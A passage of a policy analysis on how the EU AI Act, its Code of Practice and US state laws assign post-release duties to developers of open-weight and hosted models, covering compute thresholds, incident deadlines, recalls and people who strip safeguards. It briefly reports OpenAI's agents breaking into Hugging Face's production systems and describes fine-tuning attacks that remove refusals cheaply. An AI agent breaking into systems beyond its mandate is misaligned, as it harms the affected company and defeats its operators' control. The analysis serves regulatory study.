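Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well above the threshold. Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used about one-fourteenth of the threshold amount. The other small models in TamperBench are also below the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties don't automatically apply to developers for these smaller models.

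The threshold can miss capable models because many newer ones use only part of their weights for each token. A hypothetical model with 750 billion weights that used 40 billion of them per token would need 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 28 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

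Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of open-weight models below this level don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

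The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. The exemptions mostly waive paperwork, which is less necessary when anyone can inspect the model. But being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous, and under the Act's introductory recitals, openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt such models.

### Dates and enforcement

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged:

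| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |

All the powers discussed here therefore apply as of December 2026, but Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, into compliance.

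The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. Developers that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply in another way.

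The Commission's AI Office supervises them. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

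The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

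### Five duties that continue after release

The table compares a host with a developer that has published its weights. The quotations come from the Act, except those on monitoring, which come from the Code.

| Duty | Operative words | How a host complies | What a publisher of weights can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "appropriate post-market monitoring" | Reviews use of its service and pays for reports of flaws | Watches forums, malware and altered copies, and collects reports from users |
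| Serious-incident reports | "without undue delay" | Traces the incident in its logs and reports it | Reports incidents it learns of from victims, police or the press |
| Corrective measures | "possible corrective measures" | Patches the model, bans accounts or rolls back | Publishes a corrected version, warns users and offers filters that others can run |
| Security of the weights | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Protects the weights for as long as it keeps them | Protects them until publication |
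| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "withdraw or recall the model" | Switches the model off, in the EU or everywhere | Stops distributing it and asks platforms to remove copies |

**Monitoring** is possible without a server, though it reveals much less. The Code's examples include searching software repositories, known malware and social media for signs of how people use a model. Tse and colleagues add that a developer can hide a fingerprint in the weights to help trace altered copies, although people can remove it with some effort. A developer can also infer how people might abuse its model from how they abuse similar hosted models. If the developer also runs a service based on its model, it must monitor that service.

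The Code also requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to provide access, so developers who do this have already met part of the requirement. The Code bars developers from retaliating against these evaluators if the evaluators follow certain rules. Developers also normally can't block the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

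**Serious-incident reports** have fixed deadlines in the Code:

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

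The clock starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so

longest time from harm to report = time to learn of the model's involvement + deadline

OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, 2026, and OpenAI found evidence of their involvement on July 20. Under the five-day limit, a report would have been due by July 25, two weeks after the break-in started. OpenAI could check what its own agents had done. If a criminal had used a downloaded model instead, the model's developer might never have learned of the break-in, in which case no report would have been due.

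**Corrective measures** depend most on being able to change the model. The Code calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, and suited to how the developer releases the model. A host can meet this standard partly through later patches, but a publisher has to meet it on the day of release. TamperBench's results suggest that refusals won't be enough if the model would be dangerous without them. The Code also requires a safety margin in case someone switches off the safeguards, similar to the margin needed in pre-release testing.

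Developers must update their safety report when new evidence seriously undermines it. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and uses have stayed the same. Unchanged weights may not be enough to qualify for this exception, because new tools can make the same weights more dangerous, and the Code lists that as a reason for an update.

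A host must finish a new assessment before making a change that would undermine the report's conclusions. An ordinary patch against a jailbreak shouldn't trigger this rule, but loosening a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, could. The rule therefore mostly slows changes that add risk.

**Security of the weights** is the only duty that the Code explicitly ends at publication, since anyone can then download them. The Code also lifts this duty for a hosted model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, so a strong open-weight release can free hosts of weaker models from it. This exemption makes sense if a thief would gain nothing from the weaker model, but a model can be weaker overall and still better at biology. The exemption's effect therefore depends on how the AI Office interprets "inferior".

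Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request lesser measures if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand access to the model and its source code for such an evaluation. Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request.

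A host can withdraw a model within hours and can limit the withdrawal to users in the EU by location. This is easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. A publisher of weights can't recall copies that other people hold. The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, removal from service or disabling, so a sincere effort might be enough even if copies survive. This reading is uncertain because the definition covers AI systems, while Article 93 covers models.

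The rules on fines support this, because the Commission must find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The Commission would find it hard to fine a developer for copies beyond its reach if the developer had done everything feasible to withdraw the model. It could still fine the developer for releasing the model without a proper assessment.

### When someone who modifies a model takes on duties

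Millions of people can alter a published model, and the Act doesn't treat each of them as a new provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify or fine-tune a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative test, which is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

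threshold for a modifier = training calculations of the original ÷ 3

For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If someone removed its safeguards by running eight H100 GPUs for 100 hours, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, they would use about 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly 1/11,000 of the threshold.

Under the guidelines' numerical test, a person who strips out a model's safeguards and shares the result has no systemic-risk duties, while a company that spends months improving the model might. The amount of computing used is a reasonable measure of how much ability someone adds to a model, but a poor one of how much protection they remove. Tse and colleagues describe the criterion more broadly, as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals could meet that description, even though it does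 not meet the numerical test.

The extent of the original developer's responsibility for harm done with an altered copy is also unsettled. The Code requires the developer to consider fine-tuning attacks before release, so the developer can't treat them as unforeseeable. Ordinary criminal law still applies to someone who uses an altered model to commit a crime, but investigators must identify that person to enforce it.

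### State laws in the US

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

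| Law | Main duty after release | Treatment of copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to recall them; harm they cause can count as an incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No duty to recall them; the developer has to learn of an incident before it can report it |
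| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year from 2028, besides publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Auditors can examine the company's practices, but not copies on private machines |

Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines the term to include letting others copy or modify a model. The largest developers must describe how they protect their "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends at publication, much as the Code's does.

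The law's incident categories also fit hosted models better. One is unauthorized access to or modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, which may not cover someone who alters published weights under a license that allows it. Another is catastrophic harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack using a downloaded copy could cause such harm, but a smaller attack might not have to be reported.

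A shorter reporting deadline helps little if the developer is slow to learn of an incident. A developer that takes 60 days to discover that its model was involved must report within 63 days of the harm in New York and 75 in California, a difference of only 12 days.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. It leaves out some very large open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold.

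The audits in Illinois could find faults that a company doesn't report. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as the first any state requires of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a host patches reported flaws on time and runs its classifiers on all the traffic it should. Such checks would have been useful during Anthropic's eleven-month gap. For a publisher of weights, an audit before release would be more useful than one a year later.

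### SB 1047's shutdown duty and the federal bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

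The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and altered versions "controlled by a developer". Developers would have had to be able to switch off everything they hosted and their own copies of models they released, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill also required developers, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to prevent it and its altered versions from causing or enabling critical harm. A version altered by someone else still counted as the original developer's unless the modifier had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning and passed a computing threshold. The original developer's duty would therefore have covered a version whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars. For publishers, this duty was probably a greater legal risk than the shutdown duty.

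The proposed federal "AI Kill Switch" bill revives the idea of a mandatory shutdown, but it had not become law by early December 2026. If it is still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The shutdown duty in any such bill would hardly affect published weights if it had a limit like SB 1047's, but without that limit a developer could comply only by not publishing weights.

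### Empty duties or a ban

One criticism of post-release duties is that they accomplish little for open weights. A developer can watch forums, write to platforms and report the few incidents it hears about, while people keep using the model as before. Publishing the weights can also make compliance cheaper, because the developer no longer has to secure them and has less traffic to monitor.

Changing the license, which the Code lists as one way to restrict a model, is similarly weak. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their license prohibited it. They conclude that the technical availability of weights matters more than legal restrictions.

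The opposite criticism is that the duties could amount to a ban. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that SB 1047's kill-switch requirement would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might delete. Limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control answers much of this objection, but the EU's Code raises a similar one. It allows developers to proceed only if a model's risks "are and will remain acceptable". Because released weights can't be recalled, a strict regulator could read this to mean that the risks must stay acceptable under every attack people might invent in the coming years.

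The Code's wording makes a general ban on publishing the weights of systemic-risk models unlikely. Its security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, and it lists not publishing them "initially" as one possible safeguard. Neither provision would make sense if developers could never publish these weights.

The Code in effect forbids publishing a model whose dangers would be unacceptable without safeguards. This is not an accident of drafting, since the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai places the same models in its red zone.

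Recalls and most incident reports accomplish little once a model's weights are released. But the same rules also require developers to test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable before release, when they can still hold it back. Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because developers make the first assessment themselves, the AI Office has few people to check it, and fines are hard to collect from a company with no business in the EU.

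Lawmakers could also put duties on the platforms that host released models and the companies that run them for customers. Tse and colleagues see these as the main places left to check identities and monitor use after release. They note that platforms don't reliably apply a model's use restrictions to altered copies that people re-upload. A law could require platforms to do this and to act on a developer's withdrawal notice by a deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily illegal.

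Platform duties would not affect private copies. Duties on companies that run models for customers could achieve more, because these companies control the services through which customers use the models. This would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. SB 1047 included a version of this idea, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down the computing those customers used to train or run models.

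Legal duties for people who modify models would be better triggered by publishing a version of a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards than by how much computing the modification uses. A few accounts publish the altered models that receive most of the downloads, so such a rule could affect many downloads while applying to a small number of people. It would need an exception for security researchers, and anonymous publishers could move to torrents or to platforms in other countries.
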